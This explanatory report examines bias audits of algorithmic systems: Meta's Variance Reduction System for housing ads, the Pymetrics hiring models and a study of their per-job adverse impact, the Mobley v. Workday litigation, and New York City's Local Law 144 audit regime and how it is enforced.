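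During the review, questions about the artificial data led Meta to discover that its software sometimes sampled too few users to measure the eligible audience properly. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse also noticed that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because advertisers had labelled them as both housing and another category, such as jobs. Meta still met the targets once Guidehouse included these ads. The reviewer's formal powers were broader than these checks suggest. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes.

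### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues acted as ordinary advertisers and tested the VRS by running the same ad with and without it. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers could not run a housing ad without the VRS. Instead, they chose ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switched the VRS on. The six ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

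The researchers drew their audience lists from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race and sex. Each list contained 7,500 people from each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it did report the media market where they lived. For the tests of race, the researchers took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, so that they could tell a viewer's race from their location.

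Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two copies went to different lists so that they would not bid against each other. They could therefore face different competition from other advertisers, so the researchers repeated each test on three sets of lists. Six ads, two characteristics and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

Without the VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS.

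The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the VRS switched on. The estimates were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is partly circular because it assumes that the system hits its target on average. But the estimates closely match the make-up of the lists after Meta linked the names to accounts, which was about 43% Black and 45% male. The system also brought very different ads close to the same racial split, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

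With the VRS, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. The researchers noticed that the system took a few hours to start working, so these figures could be different in campaigns that run for weeks.

Meta's voluntary extension to other ads achieved much less. The researchers labelled the hair product ad in different ways and ran each version on three lists:

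| Label on the hair product ad | Share of impressions shown to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit versions of the ad. Meta had said that these categories used the same system, but the settlement set no targets for them. The comparison covers only one ad, so it shows that the voluntary version of the system can be much weaker, but not how it performs on job and credit ads in general.

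### Three gaps in the terms

The settlement measures variance by counting impressions, including repeat views by the same person, but someone looking for a home needs to see an ad at least once. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Both groups receive 100 impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women. The researchers recommend counting the people reached in each group instead.

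The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Up to 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions could exceed the 10% limit for race, even if those were the ads with the most impressions. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers took about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, compared with 19% for a random 19% of the ads.

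This is a loophole in the terms, but the study does not show that Meta used it. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads, so Meta was not allowed to switch it off for big advertisers. However, the system could have worked less well on their ads while Meta still met every target. Guidehouse's results were slightly better for ads above 1,000 impressions than for the wider group, though that threshold is too low to show much about the largest campaigns. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

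The terms also permit levelling down, making groups equal by giving the better-off group less. If 600 men and 400 women would see an ad, the system can remove the gap by showing it to 400 of each, without showing it to any more women. Imana and colleagues looked for this effect in six pairs of hair product ads. In four, including all three that compared men and women, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number.

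The harm from levelling down depends on what the ad offers. Only one household can rent the landlord's flat, so a woman who sees the ad has a better chance of getting it if fewer men apply. A university with spare places or an insurer can serve everyone who responds, so showing its ad to fewer people leaves some worse off and helps no one. The settlement could have prevented this by requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total audience.

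### Splitting the budget instead

The researchers then tested whether a fairer audience has to be smaller. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. The higher costs under the VRS therefore came from Meta's design, at least for these ads.

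Dividing the money equally does not guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach than another. Most advertisers also couldn't use the method themselves, because they rarely know the race of their audience and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options to target people by protected characteristics. Meta could split budgets for them using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. But this would openly divide ad spending by race and sex, so it might be more exposed to a disparate treatment claim than a system that adjusts bids without receiving anyone's race or sex.

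### After court oversight

The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, but the public record of the system's performance ends much earlier. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no Guidehouse report on any period after August 2024. Meta last updated its announcement of the VRS in December 2023. Neither page shows whether the system is still running.

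Meta's limits on targeting appear to be unchanged. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (2026), updated in May, requires housing, job and finance advertisers in the US to include all genders and all ages from 18, and bars them from selecting an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, found that Meta reworded two sentences of its help page on these ads between 28 June and 1 August, but did not add or remove any.

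Meta has given its algorithms a larger role in choosing the audience. *Meta's AI comes for housing and financial services ads*, an article in the advertising agency newsletter The Thread, reported before oversight ended that Meta was opening its automated tool Advantage+ Audience to these categories, which had been off limits. According to *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), the tool became the default on 29 July 2026 for new housing, job and finance campaigns that advertisers create through Meta's programming interface, unless they narrow the audience themselves. Advertisers can still turn it off. A wider audience could include people an advertiser would have left out, but it also leaves more of the selection to the delivery stage, where Ali and colleagues found skew. This makes it more important to know whether the VRS is still working.

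Researchers who want to find out will have to adapt their method, because on 22 June 2026 Meta stopped reporting results by the media markets that Imana and colleagues had used to infer race. Meta replaced them with markets defined by the measurement company Comscore (Meta, *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes*, 2026). An auditor could probably rebuild the test by matching voters' addresses to the new markets.

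### Rulings on job ads in Europe

Advertisers in Europe also cannot target Facebook job ads by sex, but Austin's announcement does not extend the VRS there. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation, had brought the complaint using test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness. The institute concluded that Meta had not rebutted the evidence of indirect discrimination.

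France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and recommended that Meta make its delivery of job ads non-discriminatory. Neither body is a court and their decisions are not binding, but both treat the platform as responsible for a skewed audience even when the employer has asked for a neutral one. In the US, Meta accepted measurable limits on that skew only for housing ads.

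## Pymetrics: a hiring tool tested in aggregate and job by job

Pymetrics sells screening software that affects which applicants get an interview. Applicants play online games, and a model recommends those who play like the employer's best staff. Pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before release, and a 2020 audit found that the company applied the rule correctly. In May 2026, a study of 4 million real applications found that the recommendations passed the rule when the researchers pooled all the jobs, but failed it for many individual jobs.

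### From games to a recommendation

The tool's twelve core games come from psychology experiments. Pymetrics uses them to measure traits such as risk tolerance, which one game tests with balloons that can pop. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a separate model for each role:

1. The employer picked out strong performers in the role, typically 50 to 100, and they played the games.
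2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players to stand in for likely applicants.
3. A data scientist trained models to tell the two groups apart by their gameplay alone, and searched for a combination of features that predicted well with little disparity.
4. The data scientist ran the models on a separate test set, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.
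5. Pymetrics released the most predictive model in which every group's pass rate was at least 80% of the highest group's. The model had to meet this standard at two cut-offs, one that passed the top half of players and one that passed the top 30%.

If no model met the standard, the company worked with the employer to choose the strong performers differently, or gave up. Race and sex influence which model the company releases, as in lenders' searches for less discriminatory models, but the same model assesses every applicant for a job.

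### An audit with agreed limits

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University examined this process in the summer of 2020. They call their work a cooperative audit, because outsiders did the testing with the company's consent and access to its code. They agreed on five questions with Pymetrics:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as inputs?
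- Could an employer get a biased model past the test by supplying faulty or manipulated data?
- Could a careless or malicious Pymetrics employee release an unfair model?
- Does the way the company prepares its data make the test unreliable?

The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or whether models stayed fair after release.

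Pymetrics gave the auditors internal documents, source code and the working files for seven completed models, including the full data for one of them. It paid for the audit through a grant to the university before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, but according to the paper they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

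The tool passed the audit. The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race, sex or obvious proxies such as postcodes. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating an employer's data, and failed. But they found that the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

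The auditors also found that gameplay data was missing more often for some groups than for others. Pymetrics replaced missing values with the median, which could have distorted the test, but the model the auditors examined still passed when they filled in the values in other ways.

The auditors could not directly check whether the test set resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They were less worried about this because Pymetrics said it re-tested released models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the re-testing.

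### A pooled pass and a failed job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the models' recommendations for real applicants. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the research. The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a rejection. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

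Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier published pooled results that also passed. But US guidelines assess each job separately, and a pooled ratio can hide a failure. Suppose a vendor screens 1,000 people from each of two groups for each of two jobs:

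| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 600 (60%) | 420 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 1,100 (55%) | 1,020 (51%) | 0.93 |

The finance job fails, but the pooled figures pass because the warehouse model favours group B. That does not help anyone from group B who wants to work in finance. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives a similar example in an interview, Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), and says it is roughly the pattern they found.

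A pooled impact ratio can pass even if the ratio for every job fails. Suppose one job's model recommends 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and another's recommends 40% and 30%. Both have an impact ratio of 0.75. If group A splits evenly between the jobs and 90% of group B apply for the first, the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has, if one group mostly applies for jobs with low pass rates.

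Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correcting for multiple tests | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
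| Adverse impact, after correcting | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

The last two rows use the corrected counts. Few positions had adverse impact by sex alone (17 against women and one against men). The figures were higher for combined groups, which the 2020 audit left out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase may come from comparing more groups, because the highest rate tends to rise with the number of groups.

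### What the 25.87% figure means

About a quarter of the applications from people who said they were Black went to positions where the model recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the top group's rate. The models still recommended many Black applicants for these positions, so that share overstates how many applications lost a recommendation because of the disparity. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the top group's rate, they would have made 11,513 more recommendations, equal to 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320 more recommendations, or 3.75% of their applications.

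The figure is also a share of applications rather than of applicants. If someone applies to four positions and one of them has adverse impact, only 25% of their applications went to such a position, but they count fully among the 30.70% of Black applicants who applied to at least one. Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* and the headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) both present the application figures as shares of applicants.

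Adverse impact alone also does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory model existed. US law would not cover some of the positions, since only about a third of the applicants who gave a country lived in the United States.

### Why a model can pass its test and fail in use

Pooling explains why Pymetrics' published results looked acceptable, but not why individual models failed even though the company had tested each one separately before release. The most likely explanation is that the people in the test set differed from those who applied.

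A hypothetical model recommends 70% of people who readily take risks and 30% of everyone else. In the test set, 50% of group A and 45% of group B readily take risks, so the model recommends 50% of group A and 48% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.96, and the model passes easily. A trading firm then uses it on applicants among whom 80% of group A and 35% of group B readily take risks. The unchanged model now recommends 62% of group A and 44% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.71.

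Luck in the search can also make a lender's chosen model look fairer than it is, but it probably played a smaller part here. With about 2,000 people in each racial group and a pass rate near 50%, random error in the ratio has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. A model with a true ratio of 0.78 could easily pass by chance, but one with a true ratio of 0.6 could not.

Employers could also set stricter cut-offs, which usually lower the ratio of the lower-scoring group's pass rate to the higher-scoring group's. If two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ratio is 0.84 when half of the higher-scoring group passes but 0.69 when a tenth does. Employers who interviewed only the highest-rated applicants may therefore have had larger disparities than the study measured.

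The study does not show whether Pymetrics re-tested its models as promised, because a model it had withdrawn would still appear in the records. Re-testing also requires data on race, which was missing for 60% of applicants. Employers could choose not to let Pymetrics collect this data.

Nobody has established what caused the disparities. Bana suspects that gameplay acts as a proxy for race, and notes that taking risks means something different to a person at the poverty line. She adds that the employees whose gameplay trained the models were probably not diverse.

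### Doubts about the count

To limit false alarms from hundreds of separate tests, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results at or below 5%. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and sets a stricter p-value threshold when fewer results have low p-values. With 100 tests, for instance, ten results can be flagged only if each has a p-value of at most 0.5%. The correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which about four could be false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected count may still matter in practice, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

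The correction does not address the error introduced by comparing each group with whichever group had the highest rate for that position. The highest rate is partly due to luck, so the other groups' ratios look worse than they are. This error should affect Hispanic applicants about as much as Black applicants, since the data contain similar numbers of both, but only six positions had adverse impact against Hispanic applicants. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82.

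The missing data on race are a more serious problem. The researchers expect they undercounted the harm, because they had to leave out many applicants and some positions. But if people who report their race differ from those who don't, the measured rates could be wrong in either direction.

Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

### When every model rejects the same person

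If many employers use one vendor, an applicant whom its models undervalue may have few other places to apply. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues raised this possibility in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) examines whether employers do better sharing one accurate ranking or using less accurate rankings of their own.

In the Pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The figure for four is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, while the figure for ten covers only 522, of whom about 21 got no recommendation. Some of the ten positions may also have been at the same employer.

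To compare these rates with chance, the researchers calculated how often every position would reject the same person if the decisions were independent:

P(rejected by all) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, s₂ the share for the second, and so on up to sₖ. The researchers calculated the result for the positions each applicant had applied to, then averaged it over all applicants. If four positions each independently rejected the average share of 41.8%, all four would reject the same person about 3% of the time. The observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than chance for every number of applications.

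The researchers then applied the same calculation to an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of rejection by every firm in that experiment matched the rate expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Suppose four recruiters work independently, and each rejects 20% of strong candidates and 64% of weak ones. If half the candidates are strong, each recruiter rejects 42% of candidates overall, yet all four reject the same person about 8% of the time. Much of the excess could therefore reflect real differences between applicants, which the researchers could not measure.

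Pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for 330 days. This made the same person more likely to be rejected repeatedly, because one bad session could count against them in every application during that time. At least 42 models also served more than one employer, so a person who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both, though few people did so.

Applying more widely would have lowered applicants' risk of being rejected by every model. When Pymetrics ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions connected to their earlier choices through shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

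### Checking a correction with fictitious applicants

Selection rates alone cannot show whether a gap between groups comes from discrimination or from differences between applicants. Audit studies with fictitious CVs can isolate discrimination because researchers assign characteristics such as age at random. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from a large audit study of age discrimination to test a common correction, which resamples the training data until each group has the same hiring rate. The correction appeared to achieve parity by the usual measures, but when they measured it properly with the audit data, they found a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

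For example, suppose employers call back 60% of younger and 50% of older applicants with strong CVs, and 30% and 20% of those with weak CVs. If half of the younger applicants and five-sixths of the older ones in a dataset have strong CVs, employers call back 45% of each group. The overall rates are equal, but an older applicant is 10 percentage points less likely to get a call than a younger one with an equally good CV. A model trained on these data can learn to prefer younger applicants.

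Sariola and colleagues found they could overcome the problem by using audit data to estimate how much age itself changes each applicant's chances. Their approach would be hard to apply to Pymetrics, because it is easier to invent a CV than a realistic way of playing twelve games.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main court case on vendors' liability concerns Workday, which supplies personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He and the other plaintiffs claim discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

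*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that in July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco allowed the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers to proceed, because its tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others. By contrast, the court said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 takes no part in the hiring decision. On this reasoning, Workday may be liable for its own AI, but not for criteria that an employer chose.

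In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over sue Workday together. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court rejected the argument that the tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. It held that the applicants' shared injury was being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this preliminary step as a low bar. Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday.

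The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because those customers control it. It also ruled that Workday could keep its bias testing of one tool confidential, because the company's lawyers had used the results to give legal advice. Employers that rely on a vendor's tests may therefore be unable to use them in their own defence.

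On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data don't include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most applications fail at any employer, and the legal question is whether the tools make failure more likely for a protected group.

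Workday also argues that the court would have to examine each job separately, because each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject. The Pymetrics study gives this argument some support, since one vendor's models had adverse impact in some jobs but not in others. This also shows why plaintiffs need data on individual jobs, which in this case the employers hold. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

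## New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. Employers must also publish the audit results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published an audit, and there is no good evidence that the law has changed who gets hired.

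### Which tools count, and who may audit them

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or sort candidates, but only if the output weighs heavily in the decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out three ways to meet that condition:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
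- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule other evidence, including a recruiter's judgement.

A firm that gives a CV-scoring program's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. A firm that gives the same program's score 50% and a single interview 50% probably doesn't need one, although the score matters more there, because the score does not outweigh the interview.

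The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests licensing auditors and stopping clients from shopping around for a favourable opinion. Auditors also depend on clients for data, and the law doesn't specify how much access clients must give them.

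The employer must post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the impact ratios. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one.

Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit, failing to post its results or failing to give the required notice.

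### The two calculations

For a tool that gives a yes or no, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The city modelled these calculations on federal guidelines that the EEOC plans to withdraw, but its rule states the formula itself, so the requirement should still apply after the withdrawal.

The rule includes an invented example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), an impact ratio of 0.84. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio of 0.79 is the only one below 0.8.

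An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could lawfully leave out the one low ratio in the example. The auditor must still explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. A ratio based on 17 people is weak evidence anyway, but Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often excluded the same groups, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The law does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

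For a tool that gives a score, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. Take 100 men and 100 women who apply to an employer that interviews only the top 30:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
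| Score high enough for an interview | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

The audit only has to report the first row. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own, and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. The method can also fail when many applicants tie. If a tool awards up to five stars and 60% of applicants get all five, the median is five stars and nobody scores above it, so every group has a scoring rate of zero.

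### Real, pooled and invented data

The auditor normally uses records of the tool's past decisions, and a vendor may pool records from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so the results may provide almost no information about that employer. Pooling can also hide disparities in individual jobs, as it did at Pymetrics.

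If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the summary must explain why and where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the reports they collected. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 regardless of how the real tool scores people.

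### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about shops or warehouses.

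Outsiders can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers with poor audit results have a reason not to publish them. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios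 in the Cornell collection were below 0.8.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, compared with nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell figures. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had the 2.3% chance of being low that the Cornell figures imply, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women alone.

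Some auditors calculated impact ratios incorrectly. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The mistake can hide a low ratio. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third has a ratio of 0.70, but an auditor who divides by the second group's rate will report 0.84.

Missing data on race and sex are a bigger problem, affecting 83% of the audits. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) found that the share of applicants with missing data ranged from under 3% to over 50%. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios and only have to report how many there were.

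To see how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, then:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

In the city's example, 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool instead selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

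By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 missing applicants would be Black under that assumption, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77.

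Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for people whose race is unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool had selected 118 of these 250 people, it would have rejected at most 132 unidentified Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63, with the other groups' rates held constant.

Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate bias, mostly because of shortcomings that the rules allow. Some companies nevertheless presented them as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had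 failed a tool.

### Two complaints in two years

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

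Job seekers can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using, and those who tried might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting carries out audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

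The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Gerchick works. Those lists included only companies that had published something, so the review could not catch employers that hadn't.

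The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely used it.

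The department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In a speech in autumn 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, but it reports that the department's proposed new rules concern hidden fees and chatbots.

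The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect city employees, including in hiring. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal. Neither measure changes what a bias audit must contain.

### Whether hiring has changed

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination or increasing it. The law didn't require employers to record selection rates before it took effect, so there is no baseline. The published ratios can't show a trend either, because employers decide whether to publish. For example, if five employers post audits with a lowest ratio of 0.9 and five post audits with a lowest ratio of 0.7, the average is 0.80. If three employers in the second group remove their audits, the average rises to 0.84, although no tool has changed.

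Comparing the same employer's audits over time would avoid that problem, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period, and without version numbers the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

One company told the Cornell researchers that, because of the law, it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Whether its applicants benefited depends on how its recruiters choose, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters. A study could compare the company's selection rates in New York with those in other cities before and after the change, but it would need the company's private records.

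### Audits for show, or data nobody had before

Ogbanufe calls the audits symbolic compliance, meaning that organisations adopt the form of accountability without much of its substance. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* similarly argues that fairness audits in general can protect a company from further scrutiny, while nothing obliges the company to fix what the auditor finds. New York's law fits that description closely, because no result counts as failing and an audit of random numbers can replace a test of the tool.

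But the audits seem to be more than show, since some employers paid for one and then withheld it, presumably because they thought the numbers could hurt them. Publication has also given researchers material they rarely get from companies. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into a public dataset, and the Comptroller used lists compiled by the ACLU and Cornell to show how little the department had caught.

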